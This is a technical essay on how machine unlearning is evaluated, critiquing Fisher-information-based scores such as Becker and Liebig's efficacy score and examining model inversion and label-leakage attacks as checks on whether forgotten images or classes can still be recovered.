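Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. Unlike the displacement of the weights, it can be computed on the forget set, and this doesn't require a retrained model. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, Becker and Liebig (2022) turned it into a score for unlearning. Their experiment contradicted both of their predictions for the score, and their paper describes one number as both information and uncertainty, which are opposites in statistics.

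### The matrix, its diagonal and its trace

For an image $x$ and a class $y$, let $g(x,y)=\nabla_w \ln p_w(y\mid x)$ be the list of slopes of the log-probability, one per weight. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of these slopes over $n$ images:

$$F = \frac1n\sum_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\,g(x,y)^\top\big].$$

The classes $y$ come from the network's predictions. If the network gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the slopes for "cat" get weight 0.7 and the slopes for "dog" get weight 0.3, whatever the picture shows.

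The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new class probabilities, averaged over the images, is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. Moving a single weight by 0.01 therefore changes the predictions by about 0.005 nats if its diagonal entry $F_{ii}$ is 100, but by only about 0.0000005 nats if the entry is 0.01.

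For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the full matrix has about $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store. Researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight and ignores how weights act together. The sum of the diagonal is the Fisher trace, a single number for the whole network.

### Sampled labels and true labels

Many papers replace the network's own labels with the true ones from the dataset. The diagonal then becomes

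$$\tilde F_{ii}=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_w(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 ,$$

which machine-learning researchers call the *empirical Fisher*. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that the name is misleading. The true labels are not samples from the model's predictions, so $\tilde F$ is not an estimate of $F$, and it may contain no useful information about curvature.

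In the simplest example, a model predicts a number $f$ with error $r$. The Fisher information is the squared slope of $f$, and the empirical Fisher is this squared slope multiplied by $r^2$. As the model fits its training data more closely, $r$ shrinks and the empirical Fisher goes to zero, even though the loss is as curved as before.

The two versions agree at the minimum if the model can reproduce the true label probabilities and has enough data for its size. Deep networks that fit their training sets almost perfectly don't have enough data for their size, and even a highly accurate model may be unable to reproduce the true probabilities. In logistic regressions that Kunstner and colleagues fitted to artificial data, the two versions agreed for a model with 73% accuracy but disagreed for models with 85% or more, because the more accurate models were built on wrong assumptions about how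 the data were spread.

The empirical Fisher has no advantage in computing time or memory over an estimate that uses labels drawn from the model's predictions. Drawing one such label per image gives an unbiased estimate of $F$ for the same amount of work. *SUV* (2025), which presents a method for making language models forget copyrighted text, says it uses the empirical Fisher because of the full matrix's size, but keeping only the diagonal saves that memory whether the labels come from the data or from the model's predictions.

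The terminology is also inconsistent, so "Fisher traces" from different papers may be different quantities. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with real images and sampled labels. Golatkar et al. and Becker and Liebig both say they use the Levenberg–Marquardt approximation, but Golatkar et al.'s formula uses labels sampled from the model, while Becker and Liebig's uses the true labels.

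### Fisher information as an unlearning tool

Fisher information entered the field as a way to decide which weights to edit. Fisher forgetting, the method that Golatkar and colleagues used on deep networks, computes the diagonal on the retain set and then adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_i=\left(\frac{\alpha}{F_{ii}}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The engineer chooses $\alpha$ to balance forgetting against accuracy. With $\alpha=10^{-12}$, a weight with $F_{ii}=1$ gets noise of 0.001, and a weight with $F_{ii}=10^{-8}$ gets noise of 0.1. A weight with $F_{ii}=0$ would get infinite noise, so practical versions clip extreme values.

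The forget set does not appear in this formula. If an engineer wants to remove 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the retain set and the noise are nearly the same whichever 100 they choose. The method relies on the forget set having shaped weights that matter little to the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier that they trained twice from the same seed, with and without pictures of the digit 5. Some of its filters, the small patterns that a convolutional layer detects, had specialised in fives and differed between the two networks, while others stayed the same. The noise destroyed the specialised filters. A network is unlikely to have filters that specialise in a hundred ordinary cat pictures.

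Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the deterministic method in the earlier experiment with 75 training seeds, does use the forget set. It compares each weight's Fisher entry on the forget set with its entry on the whole training set, and shrinks the weights whose forget-set entry is much larger.

*Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) adapted two such methods to language models. The first, "Fisher removal", raises the loss on the forget set. It multiplies the gradient by an estimate of the inverse Fisher matrix on the retain set, so that the largest changes are in directions that matter little to the retained text. Because the estimate is rough, the method can unexpectedly reduce accuracy on that text. The paper therefore also offers a version of Fisher forgetting, which adds noise instead.

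Using Fisher information to choose an edit does not prove that the edit worked. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) would count a procedure as an unlearning algorithm only if it comes with a certificate, a set of claims that an outsider can check. They argue that experimental results alone are not enough when privacy is at stake. If a method uses forget-set Fisher information to choose its edits, a later change in that quantity is especially weak evidence of forgetting, because the method was designed to act on the weights that the quantity measures.

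### The efficacy score

Becker and Liebig wanted a check that needs neither a retrained model nor an attack. They start from the empirical diagonal on the forget set $D_f$ and add up its entries:

$$\iota(w;D_f)=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\lVert\nabla_w\ln p_w(y\mid x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is the average squared length of the gradient for a single example. The efficacy score is its reciprocal,

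$$\text{efficacy}(w;D_f)=\frac{1}{\iota(w;D_f)},$$

or infinity if every gradient is zero. Despite the name, a lower score is supposed to mean better forgetting. Becker and Liebig give zero as the ideal but expect that even a retrained model will not reach it, because what it learned from the retain set also applies to the forgotten examples. They do not know what the right value would be, so they recommend the score for comparing methods.

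The trace requires a separate gradient for every forgotten example, which takes time for a large forget set. Becker and Liebig therefore derive a bound from one gradient, that of the average loss $L$ on the forget set. For any one weight, let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be its slopes on the $n$ forgotten examples. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_j g_j\Big)^2\le\frac1n\sum_j g_j^2 .$$

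Adding this up over all the weights gives

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2^2\le\iota(w;D_f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{efficacy}(w;D_f)\le\frac{1}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2^2}.$$

If two examples have slopes of 3 and 1 on the only weight, the trace is 5 and the square of the average slope is 4, so the score is 0.2 and the bound is 0.25. If the slopes are 3 and −3, the score is about 0.11, but the average slope is zero and the bound is infinite. The trace exceeds the square of the average by the variance of the gradients across examples. In the experiment, the bounds were about ten times the scores but ranked the groups of models in the same order.

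### What the score responds to

A model with one weight shows what the score measures. Let the input be 1, so that logistic regression gives the true label the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}} .$$

The slope of $\ln p$ is $1-p$, so the empirical trace is $(1-p)^2$ and the score is $1/(1-p)^2$. If the labels are sampled from the model, the Fisher information is instead $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$.

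| Probability of the true label | Empirical trace | Efficacy score | Fisher information with sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The efficacy score falls from a million to 4 when the model goes from near certainty to even odds. The score depends only on $p$, so in this model it carries the same information as the ordinary loss, $-\ln p$. A tester who can only query the model could therefore compute it. Sampled labels would not improve the score, because they give the same value whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

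A deep network adds a second factor. Let $e_y$ be the list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, $p$ the list of predicted probabilities, and $J$ the table of slopes of the class scores with respect to the weights. The gradient for one example is then $J^\top(e_y-p)$. Its length depends on the prediction error, $e_y-p$, and on how sensitive the class scores are to the weights. For the last layer alone, the squared length is

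$$\lVert e_y-p\rVert_2^2\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the list of features the layer receives.

This formula shows how the score can mislead. Becker and Liebig argue against accuracy and attacks as evidence by describing a network whose head is reset to random values while the encoder stays the same. The example counts equally against their own score. If a ten-class network gave the true class a probability of 0.999 before the reset and gives every class 0.1 afterwards, the last layer's part of the trace grows by a factor of about 800,000, although no feature has changed.

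The sensitivity factor also depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a network computes $f(x)=a\,\phi(bx)$, where $\phi$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With $a=b=1$ and an input of 1, the squared slopes of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ add up to 2. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the network gives the same output for every input, but the squared slopes add up to about 100. A company could therefore divide its efficacy score by about 50 without changing any predictions.

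### Becker and Liebig's experiment

Becker and Liebig tested the score on small fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. They used the first 100 images of each class in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale, and trained 20 models per dataset from different random weights. They then made each model forget 1% (one image), 10%, 25%, 50%, 80% or all of one class, which was the digit 3 in MNIST and ships (class 8) in CIFAR-10.

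They compared retraining from the same initial weights, Fisher forgetting, and amnesiac unlearning, the algorithm from Amnesiac Machine Learning. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the logged weight change $\Delta_{e,b}$ of every batch $D_{e,b}$ (batch $b$ in pass $e$) that contained a forgotten example:

$$w_u=w-\sum_{e,b}\mathbf{1}\big[D_f\cap D_{e,b}\neq\emptyset\big]\,\Delta_{e,b}.$$

The full log takes more than three gigabytes of memory, for a model of a few megabytes. Fifty passes over 1,000 images in batches of 32 make about 1,600 updates, and a network of this size has over half a million weights. Becker and Liebig used so few images partly to limit memory use and running time.

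They tested and rejected the hypotheses that unlearning always lowers the score on the forget set and that a lower score always means a less successful membership inference attack.

The accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, help to explain the scores:

| Share of the class forgotten | Retrained, forget set | Amnesiac, forget set | Amnesiac, retain set | Fisher forgetting, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
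| One image | 100 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 19 | 100 |
| 25% | 96 | 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 50% | 89 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| 80% | 57 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 13 | 100 |

The original and retrained models, and those from Fisher forgetting, classified every retained image correctly.

Retraining lowered the score further when more of the class was removed. The one-weight example predicts this, because the retrained model gives the missing digits less and less probability. Fisher forgetting lowered the score only slightly, whatever share of the class it was meant to remove, and the models still recognised every forgotten digit. Becker and Liebig attribute this to clipping in the method's implementation, which kept the noise too small. In the experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, the same method raised the error on a forgotten class to 100%.

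Amnesiac unlearning behaved differently. Removing a tenth of the class lowered the score compared with the original model, but removing more raised it again. For a single image, the score could end up higher than before unlearning. The membership attack became less successful as more images were forgotten, so for this method a lower score went with a more successful attack, the reverse of the second hypothesis.

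Becker and Liebig attribute the rise to the subtracted updates, each of which undoes some training. The more images the method forgets, the closer the network and its score come to those of the untrained network. A count of the batches supports this. If the batches are random, about 28% of batches of 32 from 1,000 images contain at least one of ten forgotten images, and about 97% contain at least one of a hundred. Forgetting the whole digit therefore subtracts nearly all of the training.

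The explanation fits small forget sets less well. Removing ten images leaves most of the updates in place, yet accuracy on the retain set falls to 19%, close to guessing. The remaining updates had built on the subtracted ones, so the network is probably damaged rather than partly trained. A damaged network can be confidently wrong, which makes the gradients large and the score low. If so, the score first fell because the network was damaged and then rose because the weights returned to their initial values, and neither change measures the removal of particular digits.

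Scores for single images were extremely noisy, ranging from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$ in the original models. In the one-weight model, a score of $10^{13}$ requires a probability within 0.0000003 of certainty. The score in that model never falls below 1, so a value as low as $10^{-7}$ must come from the network's sensitivity to its weights. A person who asks for one photograph to be deleted would learn little from a score that varies this much.

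The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern, but those networks had learned little. The original models classified only about 55% of their training images and 26% of the test images correctly. When the whole class was missing, a model retrained with the same settings classified only 24% of the retain set correctly, so it is a poor standard of comparison.

Becker and Liebig conclude that the score is promising for methods that move the weights towards a retrained model, and that other methods may need other measures. But a tester is partly trying to find out whether a method does this. If the score can be trusted only when the method does, it cannot settle the question alone.

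### Information or uncertainty?

Becker and Liebig interpret the trace as the amount of information the weights carry about the data, but also as the weights' uncertainty and their freedom to vary while describing the data equally well. They then argue that unlearning should lower the information and raise the uncertainty. The trace cannot measure both, since it would have to fall and rise at once. Their score follows the uncertainty interpretation, because a low score requires a large trace.

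In standard statistics, more Fisher information means less uncertainty. If someone measures a length 100 times, and each measurement has an error variance of 4, the Fisher information about the length is $100/4=25$, and the variance of the average is $1/25=0.04$. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance than the reciprocal of the information. Fisher information normally describes how much can be learned about an unknown parameter from data, but Becker and Liebig use it to describe how much can be learned about the data from the parameters.

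To link Fisher information to uncertainty, Becker and Liebig cite a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that a sharply peaked likelihood leaves the learner fairly sure of the parameters, while a flat one leaves many parameter values almost equally plausible. They suggest measuring uncertainty with a single number, either the trace of the inverse of the Fisher matrix or the smallest eigenvalue. Becker and Liebig instead use the trace of the matrix itself, which moves in the opposite direction to the trace of the inverse.

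Taking the trace first and then its reciprocal doesn't give the survey's measure either. Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher entries of 100 and 0.01 and no interaction between them. The trace of the inverse is $0.01+100=100.01$, almost all of it from the poorly determined weight. The reciprocal of the Fisher matrix's trace is $1/(100+0.01)\approx0.01$, which depends almost entirely on the well determined weight. A deep network usually has many directions with almost no Fisher information, so the trace of the inverse would be very large or infinite.

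The same confusion appears in later work. In their survey of verification methods, Xue and colleagues write that a high trace shows the model has stably encoded the forgotten data, and that successful unlearning should reduce Fisher information. This matches the original paper's wording but not its results. Retraining without the data lowered the efficacy score, which means it raised the trace, so the retrained model would have failed under the survey's rule.

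The same survey also describes TruVRF, a method by Zhou and colleagues that trains a model further on the target data and measures how far the weights move. TruVRF treats large movement as a sign of forgetting, because a model that retains the data needs little adjustment. For one small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the forget set, the movement is $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2$, and $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2^2$ is the quantity in Becker and Liebig's bound. TruVRF and the efficacy score therefore both treat a larger gradient as a sign of forgetting, which contradicts the survey's rule for the trace.

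Kunstner and colleagues suggest a more neutral description of the empirical Fisher, as the average product of each gradient with itself. A large trace then means that the forget set would change the weights a lot if training on it resumed. Large gradients can also mean fast relearning, since one step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2^2$. A network that still encodes cats but has a damaged last layer has large gradients on cat pictures and would get a high efficacy score, even though it may relearn to recognize cats within a few steps.

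Whether the trace should fall, rise or stay about the same after unlearning depends on the deletion request. A model retrained without a hundred ordinary cat pictures would still recognise most of them, so its trace on those pictures should be about the same as the original model's. In the MNIST experiment, retraining without a single image barely changed the score. A more sensible test is to check whether the unlearned model's trace falls within the range of several retrained models, though this loses the advantage of not having to retrain. The unlearned model could still have leftover features even if its trace is within that range, because the trace adds millions of slopes into one number.

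### Fisher spectra in language models

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) have since applied the empirical diagonal to language models in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They look at the whole distribution of its entries, which they call the spectrum, instead of the sum. They compute it for the original model, after unlearning and after relearning, on text from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated sources. A shift to the left means that the entries have become smaller and the predictions are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

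After a single deletion request to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, the spectrum shifted slightly, then shifted back when the model relearned the forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten text (arXiv abstracts and computer code) also recovered. Xu and colleagues then made 100 deletion requests in sequence, using gradient ascent with different step sizes to unlearn the data. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

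| Step size | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning | Fisher spectrum after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | Recovers |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | Recovers |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | Stays shifted left |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low for all three models, and only relearning showed that two of them could recover. The spectrum separates the third model from those two, so it provides information that accuracy does not. But the third model, where the shift lasted, had lost nearly everything, including the text it was supposed to keep. The lasting shift is therefore evidence of permanent damage, and gives little evidence about whether particular text was removed.

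The ruined model also shows that the trace does not always reflect how well a model fits its data. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 if a model predicts every word with certainty and grows as its predictions get worse. Perplexity on the forget set was 3.8 for the original model and about 137,000 for the ruined one after relearning. In the one-weight example, predictions this bad would make the trace as large as it can be. In the ruined model the entries shrank instead, presumably because the damaged network's outputs hardly responded to its weights. A smaller trace means a higher efficacy score, so by Becker and Liebig's measure this model would probably appear to have forgotten less than the original, while under the rule in the survey by Xue and colleagues the destruction would count as success.

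Xu and colleagues give a short theoretical argument that larger changes to the weights lower the average Fisher information. Their expansion limits the size of the change in each entry but does not determine its sign, so they are assuming the decrease. Retraining on MNIST increased the trace.

They did find a few settings in which forgetting was targeted and seemed to last. In one, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after further training on retained text, while accuracy on the retain set fell by about ten points. They inferred that the change lasted from accuracy and from distances between internal features. They also chose such a distance, not the Fisher spectrum, to summarize numerically how far a model had drifted.

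## What does it show when forgotten images can or cannot be reconstructed?

The Fisher trace reduces a network to one number, which is hard to relate to any particular picture. Model inversion produces a picture, and a tester checks whether it resembles the forgotten class. In practice, inversion can yield a meaningless image even when the network still holds the information, and it can produce a convincing image from a network that never trained on the forgotten data. Even so, the usual assumption, stated by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects*, is that the image should contain no information about the forgotten class if the unlearning worked.

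### How model inversion works

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. The tester chooses a class $y$, starts from a blank image or one with faint noise, and computes the slope of the class loss for every pixel. Each pixel then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha\,\nabla_x L(x_t,y;w),$$

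where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. From time to time the program smooths the image to remove speckle. The loop continues until the loss stops falling, or for a fixed number of steps.

A classifier with a single layer shows what kind of image comes out. If $W_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to that class, the image moves in the direction

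$$-\nabla_x L = W_y-\sum_k p_k W_k .$$

Suppose the images have three pixels, the cat row is $(2,0,1)$ and the dog row is $(0,2,1)$. A blank image gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the average row is $(1,1,1)$ and the first step towards "cat" is in the direction $(1,-1,0)$. The first pixel gets brighter and the second darker. The third counts towards the cat score but doesn't change, because it counts equally towards the dog score and so doesn't help to tell cats from dogs.

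Every cat picture in the training data helped to shape the cat row, so inversion produces a prototype that exaggerates whatever sets the class apart. It is usually not a copy of any training picture. Inversion is relevant to a request to forget all cats, but it is nearly useless for a request to forget a hundred of 5,000, because the other 4,900 would produce much the same prototype. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, reject class inversion as a check on individual samples for this reason. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a prototype may reveal what that person looks like, though not which photographs were in the training data.

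### Forgetting the digit 3

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) used inversion to compare three ways of making a ResNet-18 forget the digit 3 in MNIST. Earlier researchers had judged inversion infeasible on complex convolutional networks, but Graves and colleagues got it to work by starting from faint noise instead of a blank image, smoothing only every 500 to 1,000 steps, and continuing for a fixed number of steps even when the loss had almost stopped changing.

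All three methods started from the same trained network, and the researchers inverted the class "3" after 1, 5 and 10 further passes through the data. After ten passes of naive retraining, which is further training on the other nine digits, the images were still somewhat recognisable as a 3. Training with random wrong labels on the 3s removed any useful class information from the images almost at once. Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts logged weight updates, left dark, jumbled images that still hinted at the shape of a 3. After five and ten passes of training without 3s, the images were almost unrecognisable.

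Despite its name, naive retraining continued from the trained weights instead of starting from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the same baseline still recognised about 40% of the forgotten class after ten passes, which would be very surprising in a network that had never trained on that class. The images reconstructed from it therefore show how slowly further training erases a class. The experiment has no control model retrained from scratch without the class, so it doesn't show what images such a model would produce.

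Graves and colleagues ran several inversions on each model, kept the images that most resembled a 3, and judged them by eye because they found no acceptable measure of how recognisable an image was. Keeping the best image makes sense if the worst case matters, since an attacker needs only one recognisable image. But anyone who looks through enough blurred shapes for a 3 will eventually find one, so each model must get the same number of attempts. Selecting images for their resemblance to a 3 also gave the test an advantage over the attacker in the paper, who does not know what the class represents.

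Naive retraining did much better against membership inference. On CIFAR-100, when the request was to forget a set of individual images, the attack identified 97% of them as training data before retraining and none after three passes. The two tests used different data and different forgetting requests, so the results are not directly comparable, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

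Graves and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy, inversion and membership inference can reveal that a model leaks information, but do not measure how much it has retained. Some models are hard to invert for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

### Bad images from intact features, good images from generalisation

In a deeper network, an encoder turns the pixels into features $h(x)$ before the last layer computes the class scores. The image then moves in the direction

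$$-\nabla_x L = J^\top\Big(W_y-\sum_k p_k W_k\Big),$$

where $J$ is the table of slopes of the features with respect to the pixels. Now take a network with two classes and set its cat row equal to its dog row. The bracket is zero for every image, so inversion never changes the starting image, although the encoder still computes every feature of a cat. Deleting the cat row altogether leaves no cat score to optimise.

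A weak gradient elsewhere in the network can also make reconstruction fail. Graves and colleagues attribute the dark images from amnesiac unlearning to the small amount of gradient information available to the attack. General damage to the network could cause this lack of information as easily as removing the digit 3.

A tester can sometimes run model inversion without a network's last layer. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) reports inversion on face-recognition networks with that layer removed. This matters for unlearning because, as *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) points out, images of a forgotten class can remain clustered in the features even when the outputs no longer identify them.

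Conversely, a recognisable image does not prove that information is left over. If the request covers a hundred cat pictures, inverting a retrained model will still produce a cat. If it covers the whole class, the retrained model has had no examples that would teach it to answer "cat", so inverting that output should give nothing recognisable. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) supports this, as described in *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025). The same inversion procedure gave recognisable images for the original model and random patterns for the retrained and unlearned models. This is better evidence than the digit-3 experiment, which had no retrained model for comparison, though people still had to judge whether the images revealed the class.

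Related classes make the comparison harder. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) plots the features of a ResNet-18 retrained without the automobiles in CIFAR-10. Automobiles and trucks formed separate clusters in the original model but merged in the retrained one. An inversion method that works from the features could therefore produce something like a car from what the network learned about trucks. Such an image is evidence of leftover information only if it is clearly better than those the same method produces from retrained models.

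### Scoring inverted images by confidence and entropy

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own predictions instead of a human judge. The attacker has only the unlearned model and tries to identify the forgotten class. To do this, the attacker inverts each class from several random starting points, keeps the image with the lowest class loss, and records the probabilities the model assigns to it.

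The experiments used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and ResNet-18 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For both networks, the inverted images looked like noise to people, but the original model classified them about as confidently as it classified real pictures. In a retrained model, confidence stayed high for the retained classes and fell sharply for the forgotten one.

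Two rules turn this difference into a decision. The threshold rule takes the highest probability for each class's image and marks a class as forgotten if the value falls below

$$\theta=\mu-a\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the ten classes and $a$ is adjustable. The entropy rule uses the spread of the probabilities,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

If the model gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the entropy is 0.08 nats. If it gives the first class only 40% and again divides the rest equally, the entropy is 1.99 nats. A clustering program divides the ten sets of probabilities into two groups, and the group with the higher average entropy should correspond to the forgotten classes.

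The success rate is the share of the ten classes that the attack correctly marks as forgotten or retained. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were, in per cent:

| Unlearning method | One class forgotten, threshold rule | One class forgotten, entropy rule | Three classes forgotten, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
| Further training on the retain set | 100 | 100 | 88.9 |
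| Random labels | 100 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 100 | 100 | 95.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 92.5 | 92.6 | 88.0 |
| For comparison: always answering "nothing forgotten" | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Zheng and colleagues compare their success rates with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low. When a model has forgotten one class out of ten, always answering "nothing forgotten" is correct for nine of the ten classes, or 90%. The result for gradient ascent is only slightly better than that. A black-box version of the attack, which finds its images by trial and error without gradients, averaged about 77% for a single class, below the 90% from always giving that answer.

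The white-box attack works well for the other four methods, but it does not distinguish good unlearning from bad. Retraining, the usual standard, gets nearly the same score as random labels or a little further training. Low confidence shows only that the class output no longer responds strongly, which an engineer could achieve by editing the last layer. The attack does reveal which class someone asked to remove, even when the model has been retrained.

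The retrained reference models for MNIST still gave the correct label to 28% of the images in the forgotten class, compared with less than 0.2% on each of the other three datasets. A network that has never trained on a label should hardly ever use it. The reason is unclear, but the high figure makes the MNIST models a doubtful standard for comparison.

In a test on retrained SVHN models, the white-box attack's success rate collapsed once the model had forgotten more than four classes. The threshold rule itself may explain part of this. Suppose all retained classes have one confidence value and the $k$ forgotten classes share a lower one. The forgotten classes then lie

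$$\sqrt{\frac{10-k}{k}}$$

standard deviations below the mean, however large the difference in confidence. That is 3.0 for one forgotten class, 1.2 for four and 1.0 for five. With $a=1$, the rule would find four forgotten classes and miss all five.

The same paper's second family of attacks compares weights and uses no inverted images. The attacker trains new last layers on small samples from different classes and measures how similar they are to the unlearned model's last layer. The proof behind this comparison assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, that the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and that different classes have orthogonal features. Zheng and colleagues write that real networks often don't satisfy these assumptions, and that this is the main reason for the attack's weaker results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The weight comparison kept working as the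 number of forgotten classes grew, but it requires data that the inversion attack does not.

### Generators and the problem of an automatic judge

Recent inversion methods avoid noisy images by searching only among realistic ones. They use a generator, a network trained on public pictures that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The search then minimises

$$-\ln p_w\big(y\mid G(z)\big)+\lambda R(z),$$

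where $R$ penalises unrealistic images. With a face generator, nearly every result looks like a face, so realism no longer counts as evidence. What matters is whether the face belongs to the right person.

The attacked network's own scores cannot show whether a reconstruction succeeded, because meaningless pixel patterns can score highly on the network they were reconstructed from. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) therefore uses a separate evaluation classifier, adapted to the same private data. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructed images that this classifier assigns to the intended person. The paper also reports the distance in feature space from each reconstruction to the nearest private image, and FID, a measure of how realistic and varied a set of images is. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*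 (2023) describes the evaluation classifier as a proxy for a human observer.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested that proxy in 27 set-ups. Their alternative judge was Gemini 2.0, a model that processes both text and images. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether all showed the same individual. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 94% of the matching pairs and 4% of the non-matching ones. Some of the results were:

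| Attack | Public images used by the generator | Attacked network | Success by evaluation classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FFHQ (face photographs) | ResNet-18 | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| PPA | FFHQ | MaxViT | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| IF-GMI | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | MetFaces (faces in works of art) | ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA (celebrity photographs) | VGG16 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
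| PLG-MI | FFHQ | VGG16 | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The 1.6% in the fourth row is below Gemini's error rate on photographs of different people, so it gives no evidence that any of those images showed the target. The evaluation classifier accepted 72.5% of those images. In the worst of the 27 set-ups, the classifier accepted 99% of the images that Gemini had rejected.

Ho and colleagues explain this through adversarial examples, inputs that fool a network but not a person. Inversion searches for any image that the attacked network assigns to the target, and some of the patterns it finds also fool other networks trained on the same task. An evaluation classifier assigned 89% of the failed reconstructions to the target person. As a control, they gave it the same number of ordinary photographs of strangers, each with a randomly chosen target, and it matched only 0.9% of them to that target.

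These errors matter for unlearning because testers compare networks with each other. In the PPA experiments, ResNet-18 leaked much more than MaxViT according to the evaluation classifier, but slightly less according to Gemini. A test with the wrong judge could likewise misrank an unlearned model against a retrained one.

The choice of generator also changes the result. Ho and colleagues ran the PLG-MI attack on the same VGG16 network with two generators, and Gemini recognised the target in 74% of the images from one and 48% from the other. Some of what appears in a reconstruction therefore depends on the public pictures as well as the attacked network. The study used ordinary classifiers, but a test of unlearning would have the same problem, so it would need to use the same generator on the unlearned and retrained models.

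Comparing reconstructions directly with the private images avoids relying on the evaluation classifier. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that measures of image similarity are more objective than attack accuracy, and reports that people in a user study preferred more faithful images even when those images had lower attack accuracy. But a reconstruction can resemble a private image because the model generalises, so these measures also need a retrained control.

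### Recovering individual training images

UnlearnGuard, the method that Xu, Zhu and Zhou propose, tries to recover actual training images and is therefore suited to requests about particular pictures. It relies on a theoretical result about networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If such a network separates two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and training continues long enough, the direction of its weights approaches a solution of the form

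$$w=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_w f(x_i;w),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $x_i$ is a training image. The weights are then a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training image. UnlearnGuard searches for images and values of $\lambda_i$ that reproduce the observed weights. A related formula covers more than two classes.

Xu, Zhu and Zhou scored each recovered image by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. They ran the test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with retraining from scratch as the unlearning method. When they removed individual images, SSIM fell for those images and stayed high for the retained ones. Accuracy and the results of a membership attack hardly changed, although retraining had certainly removed the images.

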